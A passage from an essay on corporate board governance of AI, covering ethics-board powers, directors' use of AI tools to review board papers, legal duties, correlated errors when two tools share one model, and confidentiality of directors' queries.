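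The board should also decide who may restart a system after a serious incident. The sponsor should not be able to do so alone, and the board needs the power to stop a system even if the sponsor objects. People who oversee AI without such power may be able to do little but resign. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

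### Can AI tools replace the training?

Directors already use generative AI to prepare for meetings, according to Governance Intelligence's *The AI-powered boardroom*, a guide sponsored by the board software company Diligent. The best argument for this is that it reduces their information disadvantage. An AI tool can read an entire board pack, compare it with last year's, list the assumptions that have changed and explain unfamiliar terms at any hour. At Centro, it might well have flagged that the accounts listed loans due within a year as long-term debt. Current systems are probably better than most directors at finding such contradictions.

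Some company lawyers suggest that directors could breach their duties by refusing to use AI. They argue that directors must take reasonable care to be informed, and that a reasonable director would use a cheap tool that reliably finds errors people miss. British law only partly supports this argument. The duty to promote the company's success depends mainly on what the director honestly believes, so a director who sincerely thinks AI would not help will usually satisfy it. But the duty of care has an objective minimum standard, which could rise as such tools become normal.

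A specific duty to use AI would be premature, since no one has shown that boards with these tools supervise better than boards without them. It could also encourage directors to run every board paper through a chatbot to protect themselves, whether or not they learn anything. Expecting each board to consider which tools it needs and record its reasons would be more useful.

An AI tool can compare only what someone gives it. Some of the facts that Star's directors needed were not in their papers, so no summary could have supplied them. The directors' tool may also miss the same faults as the one management used to write the papers. Suppose management's AI misses a certain kind of fault in 20% of papers. If the directors' tool also misses it in 20%, but independently, the fault gets past both in 4%. If both tools run on the same model and make the same mistakes, it gets past both in 20%. Nadella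 similarly argues that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. He encourages companies to use models to check one another, but warns that they can end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another.

Confidentiality is also a problem, because a board pack may contain unpublished results, legal advice and takeover plans. An approved tool with a suitable contract keeps these from outsiders, but the directors' questions need protection inside the company too. If the IT department runs the tool and reports to the chief executive, it may hold a record of a director asking whether the chief executive's forecast was misleading. The company secretary or an outside provider should control those records, under rules that the board sets.

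Directors who know little about AI cannot tell when the tool is making mistakes. They can test it as they test themselves, on practice papers with faults planted in them. If it finds nearly all the numerical contradictions but few of the missing records, the directors can spend less of their training on checking figures and more on finding missing records, for example by asking the property department how many branches the bank has ever closed.
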